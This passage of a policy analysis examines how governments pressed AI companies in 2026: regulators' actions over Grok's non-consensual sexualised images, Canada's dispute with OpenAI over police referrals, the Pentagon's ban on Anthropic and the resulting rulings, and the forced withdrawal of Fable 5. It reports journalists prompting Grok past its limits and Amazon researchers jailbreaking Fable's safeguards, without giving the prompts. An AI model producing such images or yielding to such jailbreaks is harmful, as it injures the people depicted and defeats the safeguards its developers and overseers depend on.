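| India | Remove images, review Grok, report back | Information Technology Act; threat to safe harbour | 72 hours, later 7 January | Officials said X blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts | Removals dealt with past images, not new ones |
| Malaysia | Safeguards that prevent the images | Communications law; block from 11 January | None published for the block | Extra safeguards | Regulator restored access on 23 January |
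| Indonesia | Explanation and safeguards | Rules for online services; block from 10 January | None published for the block | Written commitments | Ministry restored access on 1 February, on conditions |
| Britain | Explain how X protects users | Online Safety Act | 9 January | Reply on time; product changes on 9 and 14 January | Ofcom welcomed the changes but kept investigating |
| EU | Keep documents, then answer an investigation | Digital Services Act | Keep documents to the end of 2026 | Product changes on 9 and 14 January | Commission opened its case after both changes |

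It isn't possible to tell which government caused the change of 14 January. California's attorney general had announced an investigation that day, and advertisers and app stores also had reasons to worry. India's threat to the safe harbour, the two blocks and Ofcom's investigation all happened within a fortnight, so each government could claim credit.

The change only partly worked. After the announcement, Reuters journalists tested the Grok chatbot with photos of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people pictured hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing them by then, so a regulator that only counted images on X would have missed those the chatbot was still producing. Malaysia had restored access before the later tests.

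### Ministers with a regulator and ministers without one

Canada had no federal regulator for chatbot safety, so Solomon could not refer OpenAI to one. He relied instead on publicity, the prospect of a law, and OpenAI's wish to stay on good terms. OpenAI replied in two days, sooner than most regulators could have made it reply, but the reply consisted of promises the company wrote itself.

Ofcom's first deadline was for an explanation. It could ask for facts before remedies because it had legal powers to demand information and could expect to still be working on the case in six months. After X changed Grok on 14 January, Ofcom kept its investigation open. A minister who depends on press coverage finds it harder to keep pressing a company, because the company can end most of the coverage with an announcement.

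A regulator can use only the powers its statute gives it. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but the Reuters journalists were still getting images from the standalone chatbot, and it was unclear whether Ofcom's powers covered that. In February the government said it would close that gap.

The case of British Columbia's privacy commissioner shows how slow a legal power can be. The office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September. By 30 October, OpenAI had gone to court to challenge the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Eight months after the first request, the commissioner still didn't have the documents. In September, the company had told a California court that the families' lawsuits belonged in British Columbia, partly because evidence would be easier to compel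 there. OpenAI may have good legal grounds for both positions, but together they leave the province still waiting for evidence.

Indonesia and Malaysia had the fastest power, which was to block the chatbot. A block hurts the company immediately and doesn't depend on its cooperation, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for homework or translation. Deciding when to lift the block is also hard, because the regulator needs its own way to test whether the product has changed. Otherwise it has to accept the company's assurance, roughly as Solomon did with OpenAI.

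### Announcing the verdict first

Ministers can damage an investigation by announcing its result before it is finished. On 25 February, the morning after the meeting in Ottawa, Solomon told reporters that "of course a failure occurred". The RCMP was still investigating, and "failure" could have meant, for example, that OpenAI's staff misapplied the threshold for referral or that the threshold was too high. O'Leary conceded only that the newer criteria would have led to a referral, which doesn't show that anyone broke the old ones. Nor is it clear that a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health calls, and another warning might have changed little or might have prompted them to act.

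Solomon had no power to rule on any of this, so his remark couldn't bias a legal decision. His comments in April were riskier because the AI Safety Institute was still working on its report when he promised that "we will get accountability" and recalled telling OpenAI to protect children "or the hammer comes down". If the institute's researchers had concluded that the old threshold was reasonable, they would have had to contradict the minister who asked for their advice.

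British ministers came closer to interfering with a regulator. On 9 January, the day X's answer was due, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said she expected Ofcom to set out its next steps in "days not weeks", and promised the government's full support if Ofcom decided to block X. Ofcom opened its investigation three days later. The timing is weak evidence that Ofcom gave way to her, since it had set X's deadline before she spoke and the images were public. But if Ofcom sought a block, X's lawyers would quote Kendall to argue that the regulator had acted on her wishes instead of its own judgement.

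The EU's case is worse in one respect, because the European Commission will itself decide whether X broke the law, whereas Kendall was commenting on someone else's decision. On 5 January, three weeks before the Commission opened its investigation, a Commission spokesperson called the images "illegal" and "appalling". X could quote that remark if it challenged the decision, but it would probably need to show that the remark affected the outcome.

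European human rights law limits what officials may say about criminal suspects. In *Allenet de Ribemont v France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found that senior French police officers had violated the presumption of innocence by telling a press conference that a man had instigated a murder. The rule doesn't cover companies facing a regulator's questions, but ministers could sensibly follow it there too. Kendall could have called the images vile, told victims where to get help and confirmed that Ofcom had the case, without mentioning a timetable or a penalty.

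### Does outrage make bad rules?

The obvious worry after Tumbler Ridge is that AI companies will start reporting huge numbers of harmless people to the police. Users tell chatbots about violent fantasies, crime novels and bad days at work. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, Geist (2026) also argued against using the government's planned online harms law to regulate chatbots. Amber Mac, a technology commentator, replied that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. That is a good reason to regulate chatbots' responses, but it doesn't make users' messages any easier to interpret.

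Over-reporting could leave the police investigating mostly innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The company's excellent reviewers catch 90 of the 100 and wrongly refer only one in 10,000 of everyone else. The police then receive 90 correct referrals and about 10,000 false ones, so more than 99% of the people they visit are not planning an attack. These numbers are invented, but any screen for something this rare has the same problem. Loosening the threshold catches a few more attackers but also refers many more innocent users.

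The Canadian case gives little support to the usual argument that ministers go public because private requests have failed. Nobody has published evidence that federal ministers privately asked OpenAI to change its referral rules before February. Solomon made his first public statement the day before his staff met the company, and he criticised the company to reporters less than a day after the ministers' meeting.

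The reply is stronger in two other cases. BC's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, and the company did not comply. Malaysia blocked Grok after sending X two notices and getting answers it considered inadequate. In both cases officials could point to a specific request, a date and an unsatisfactory response, and anyone making this argument should have to do the same.

Canadian ministers were also slower to legislate than their language suggested. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University brief dated the day of the Ottawa meeting, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged them to act immediately. Instead, the government asked an expert panel whether companies should have to report imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic. By 30 April Solomon was warning that "hard cases make bad laws". The bill came four months after the shooting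 and built on online harms legislation that ministers had already been planning.

India offers a clearer example of haste. In February 2026, about a month after the Grok notice, it cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government takedown order from 36 hours to three. It had been consulting on draft rules for labelling AI-generated images since the previous autumn, but the draft did not include the three-hour limit. Three hours gives a platform little time to check whether an order is lawful, so it will tend to remove the content first and check afterwards.

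In Canada, the bigger risk of over-reporting comes from OpenAI itself. It loosened its threshold for reporting users to police without any legislature voting on it, and has since had strong reason to loosen it further. A mistaken report sends police to a harmless user, but failing to report a killer hurts the company, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had to apologise to a town in April. A statute could at least set a standard that protects companies when they reasonably decide not to report. Premier David Eby of British Columbia asked for a national threshold with consequences for failing to report, which would only push companies to report more unless the law also penalised careless referrals.

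Mandatory reporting already operates at scale for child abuse images. American law requires online services to report them to a national clearing house, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The system works partly because a reviewer can usually tell what an image shows. A referral over possible violence requires predicting what a person will do, which is much harder to get right, so Canada can't simply copy the system.

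### Choices for an official

An official should start by naming the harm precisely enough that someone could test whether it has stopped. "Grok undresses real people without their consent" is precise enough, because a few journalists were able to check it. Solomon was less precise when he said after the Ottawa meeting that companies should escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI could claim it did that in June 2025, since its reviewers looked at the account and decided the warning wasn't credible enough.

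A minister should ask for evidence before asking for remedies. Solomon asked for solutions in February, and in April he was still saying the government didn't understand "what's in the black box" of OpenAI's threshold. A better first letter would have asked what the threshold was, who applied it to this account, whether anyone recommended a referral, and how many users the company had banned for violence and how many it had reported. A company could answer most of that within a week or two. It might withhold the shooter's messages on privacy grounds, but it could describe its own procedure without them.

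The exception is a harm that is still going on. With Grok, every day spent gathering evidence meant more images, so officials were right to ask X to switch the feature off while it answered their questions. An interim request should cover only the feature that causes the harm and end once officials have established the facts.

Officials should ask every company with a comparable product the same questions. Solomon said in February that he would meet other AI companies to get a consistent approach, which was sensible because Van Rootselaar could have used any chatbot. Comparing products also helps show who is at fault. When Reuters gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused, so X couldn't easily argue that no company knew how to prevent the images.

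An official who announces a company's promises should also announce a date for checking them. Solomon could have said on 4 March that he would report in three months on whether the police contact existed, how many old cases OpenAI had rechecked and what the RCMP had concluded about them. Officials should also be willing to find that a change went too far. If nearly all the people newly referred to police turned out to be harmless, OpenAI should be able to raise its threshold again without ministers accusing it of forgetting Tumbler Ridge.

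## Bargaining over safeguards as a customer

In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer limits on Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the Trump administration went well beyond switching to another supplier.

### What a buyer may refuse

Public buyers are nearly as free as private ones to reject a supplier's terms. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the US Supreme Court held that the government can decide whom it deals with and on what terms it buys. This freedom has a democratic justification as well as a commercial one, since voters can remove the politicians who decide how an army uses its software but not the executives who write a usage policy.

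A government's reason for refusing to buy can still make the refusal unlawful. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler claimed that a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, though judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's legitimate interests as a customer.

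Officials benefit from that balancing only while they act as customers. If they tell other companies to stop dealing with the supplier, the ordinary rules on retaliation apply. The government's lawyer conceded this in the Anthropic case.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used a special version named Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

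These limits didn't worry the Pentagon at first. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

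Restricting AI to "lawful" uses rules out less than it seems to. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. American agencies can also buy some personal data that they would need a warrant to collect themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

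Anthropic had somewhat different reasons for its two limits. It argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. Testing could in principle show whether that is right, and the answer could change with a better model. On surveillance, Anthropic had a technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it also objected to the practice itself. Elected legislators have a stronger claim than a software company to settle that objection, though Anthropic could still refuse to take part.

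### From ultimatum to ban

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who led the negotiations, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful. In public, Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Hegseth said the Pentagon wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

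On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. (Anthropic's rewritten safety framework came out the same day, which raises a separate question about whether pressure influenced it.)

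The two threats contradict each other. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation would mean treating it as a danger. The threats made more sense as bargaining, because Hegseth could threaten Anthropic whether it wanted to keep the Pentagon's business or walk away.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

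At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase Claude out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

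Agencies with no military role obeyed too. The Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the government's personnel office all cut off Claude within days.

The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael finished a four-page risk memo that described Anthropic as a "hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying that "I think we are very close here."

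### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's actions in her case on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington, which heard the other case, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation at issue there while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict.

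In her final decision on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her main evidence was the reasons officials had put in writing. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic's risk level had "escalated" partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had publicly accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

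She also found that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a national security risk. A hearing might also have helped the Pentagon. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained there that it had no access to the deployed models.

The rest of Lin's ruling concerned administrative law, which requires agencies to stay within their statutes and give genuine reasons. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, though the law requires it to. The risk assessment should also have come from the under secretary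 for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no statutory basis, and the government didn't defend it.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this doesn't require a bad motive, explaining that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic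 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In the majority's view, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the 2018 Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because it acted openly | Yes, because it restricts what Claude does |
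| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When was notice due? | Beforehand, as there was no real urgency | Afterwards was enough |
| Were milder measures available? | The Pentagon showed no sign of considering them | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the ban on commercial dealings, and blocked the government-wide ban | Left the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain in place |

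Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions under different definitions. Congress also gave only the D.C. Circuit the power to review exclusions under the 2018 law, so Lin couldn't rule on that decision. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower definition. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't enforce the boycott, and other agencies can't rely on the president's order to refuse Anthropic's products.

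The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas and Rao found that it acted because Anthropic refused to sign. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the president's post and the boycott, which are hard to explain as responses to a contract term. But both courts also considered Michael's reasons for calling Anthropic a risk, and they drew opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motive.

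### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao sounded more doubtful that they could second-guess Hegseth.

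Henderson's main argument was that "manipulate" in the 2018 law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the word would not cover an honest contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

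That warning is persuasive because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of these developers could count as a supply chain risk if a defence secretary decided that the refusals threatened national security. The secretary would still have to make written findings, including that milder measures weren't reasonably available, but the majority didn't require much evidence of that in Anthropic's case.

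On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

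Lin's ruling may not be final either. The government had appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, which granted both sides' request to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Could the military depend on Claude?

The government's best argument is that a commander needs to know the software will work. A model can refuse at the wrong moment even if the company that built it has excellent motives. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

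The government had some evidence for this. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. If so, it was a poor offer, because an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for Anthropic's permission.

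Anthropic answered most of these points. The disease agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to Claude's use in the operation. The limits on surveillance and weapons were contract terms, which Anthropic couldn't enforce technically. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down.

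By the summer, the government had stopped arguing in Lin's court that Anthropic might switch Claude off mid-operation, and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version. Lawfare summarised the concern as undisclosed guardrails that would carry out the company's private view of morality. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model and decide whether to deploy it. The Washington majority wasn't satisfied, because the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever and Anthropic shapes each new one.

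The worry about future models is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Testers can try many military scenarios, but a war will produce others, and nobody can fully predict how a large model will respond to them. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued that a loss of trust set the company apart.

Signing the Pentagon's contract wouldn't have removed the risk of an unexpected refusal, because a company that has agreed to all lawful uses can still train a model that refuses one. That risk is a good reason to test thoroughly, keep a second supplier and avoid relying on Claude where a refusal could kill people. It may even justify removing Claude from military systems, but it isn't a reason to keep Claude out of a defence contractor's payroll department.

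The government's later conduct also weakens its case. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on sensitive work with a company it considered an intolerable risk, although officials can distrust a supplier and still need its product.

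### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language OpenAI published was narrower than that summary, barring the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they then stood, so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen it.

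OpenAI also relied on technical control. It would run its models only in the cloud, decide for itself which safeguards to apply, and involve its own security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added language to the deal in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

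Amodei was harsher, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticising a rival that had just taken his company's place, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Still, banning a use that might be legal protects more than banning what is already illegal.

According to press reports, Google reached a classified agreement in April that let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. The agreement stated that the AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly got no right to veto lawful operations, and agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. These limits therefore look more like a statement of shared intentions than restrictions Google could enforce.

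These deals show that the Pentagon would put some safety language in a contract if the supplier accepted lawful use as the general rule. They also make the technical case against Anthropic look weaker. OpenAI kept control over safeguards that could block a request, and those safeguards are at least as likely to interrupt an operation as a contract term that Anthropic couldn't enforce. The Pentagon might answer that it trusted OpenAI to use that control sensibly, but that would mean the dispute was about trust rather than technology.

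### Paying for politically neutral models

The Trump administration had already used purchasing power to influence what models say. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies should buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

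In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing information such as the model's general instructions and test results, without handing over its weights. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model.

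As procurement policy, this is in some ways better than the campaign against Anthropic. The administration published the rules before applying them, wrote them to cover every supplier, and stated in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer citizens' questions has good reason to reject one that lectures them about politics.

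The order's idea of neutrality is somewhat one-sided, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models shouldn't favour but gives no comparable example from the political right. Officials could easily treat an answer they dislike as evidence of bias, much as Missouri's attorney general did that same month with chatbots' rankings of presidents. For a fair test, officials would put matched questions to every model, with the politics reversed in half of them, and publish the results.

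The order could also change what the public sees, because training separate models is expensive and a developer may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make groups adopt its view on prostitution as a condition of funding for work against HIV. The government may define what it pays for, but it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably ask for a politically cautious chatbot for its own staff. Its legal position would be much weaker if it refused to buy unless the company also changed the version it sells to everyone else.

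### Declining, excluding and penalising

A government declines a contract when it stops buying, or never starts, because the terms don't suit it. It should need only an honest reason connected to the purchase. The Pentagon could have let its agreement with Anthropic run out, accepted Amodei's offer of help with the transition, and hired OpenAI. Lin emphasised that she wasn't forcing the Pentagon to use Claude, and nobody in the case disputed its freedom to pick another supplier.

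Excluding a product goes further, because it also stops the government's contractors from using it in government work. This can be necessary, because a component that might fail or leak secrets poses the same risk whether the Pentagon bought it directly or a contractor built it into something else. But the supplier loses business with companies that still want its product, so the government should have evidence of a risk in particular systems, consider milder measures and hear the supplier's side. Both statutes require some version of this.

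An official who restricts business unrelated to the government's own systems is penalising the company. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings is the clearest example. Trump's government-wide order is slightly harder to classify, since formally each agency was only choosing its own software. But it looks like a punishment because it was permanent, covered agencies with no part in national security, and came with insults and a threat of prosecution.

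Even an exclusion with narrow legal effects can damage a company's other business. Early in Lin's case, the Justice Department said that the designation before her didn't stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even as a general tool to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it with worries about the government's actions. After the September ruling on the other designation, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may find dropping them easier than proving which employees used Claude for which project.

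An agency that only wants to protect its own systems can prevent much of this by publishing the limits of an exclusion on the day it takes effect. It should name the systems and types of contract affected, state that other business with the supplier is still allowed, and explain what the supplier would have to change to get the exclusion lifted. Someone other than the contract negotiator should assess the risk. If Hegseth had done this on 27 February, contractors would have known they could keep using Claude for their other customers.

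## Asking or ordering a company to hold back a model

In June 2026, four months after ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models because it thought their safeguards were too weak. About two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to hold back a model. Days before the action against Anthropic's models, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers would voluntarily share their models with the government.

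### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Most of it directs agencies to protect their own computer systems. Section 3, on unreleased models, gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

Classified benchmarks measure a model's hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its next model is to the threshold.

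The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although people often describe them as a review before public release. A company that follows every step could therefore wait longer than 30 days before releasing its model to the public.

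Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This is a limited assurance because it covers only that section. The order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department can still use export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

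The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a reasonable case for the review window, which could let agencies find dangerous capabilities before attackers do. But it warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that hackers might target the sensitive material the government collects. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. Four days after that paper's publication, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic.

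### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further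 details.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. Axios reported that the 90-minute deadline came in the call, though some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), place it in the letter. Anthropic kept the models running past the deadline and withdrew them only after receiving a written order.

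Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down worldwide.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable stayed offline. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials could vet a list of organisations for Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable, so Fable's safety depended much more on its safeguards.

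Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That goal is much vaguer than fixing a flaw, and it gives the next developer little idea of what to change.

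### A grave flaw or a narrow one

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the day after the shutdown. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

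Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said it had seen the method find a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a flaw this narrow would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

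Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many probably harmless requests so that dangerous ones would be less likely to slip through. In its view, the jailbreak got into this safety margin but no further.

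Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, but they disagree about what this gave the researchers access to. Anthropic's tests are good evidence here because they compare Fable with named models that other researchers can test. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though she got the report from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Many of them probably wanted Fable back for their own work.

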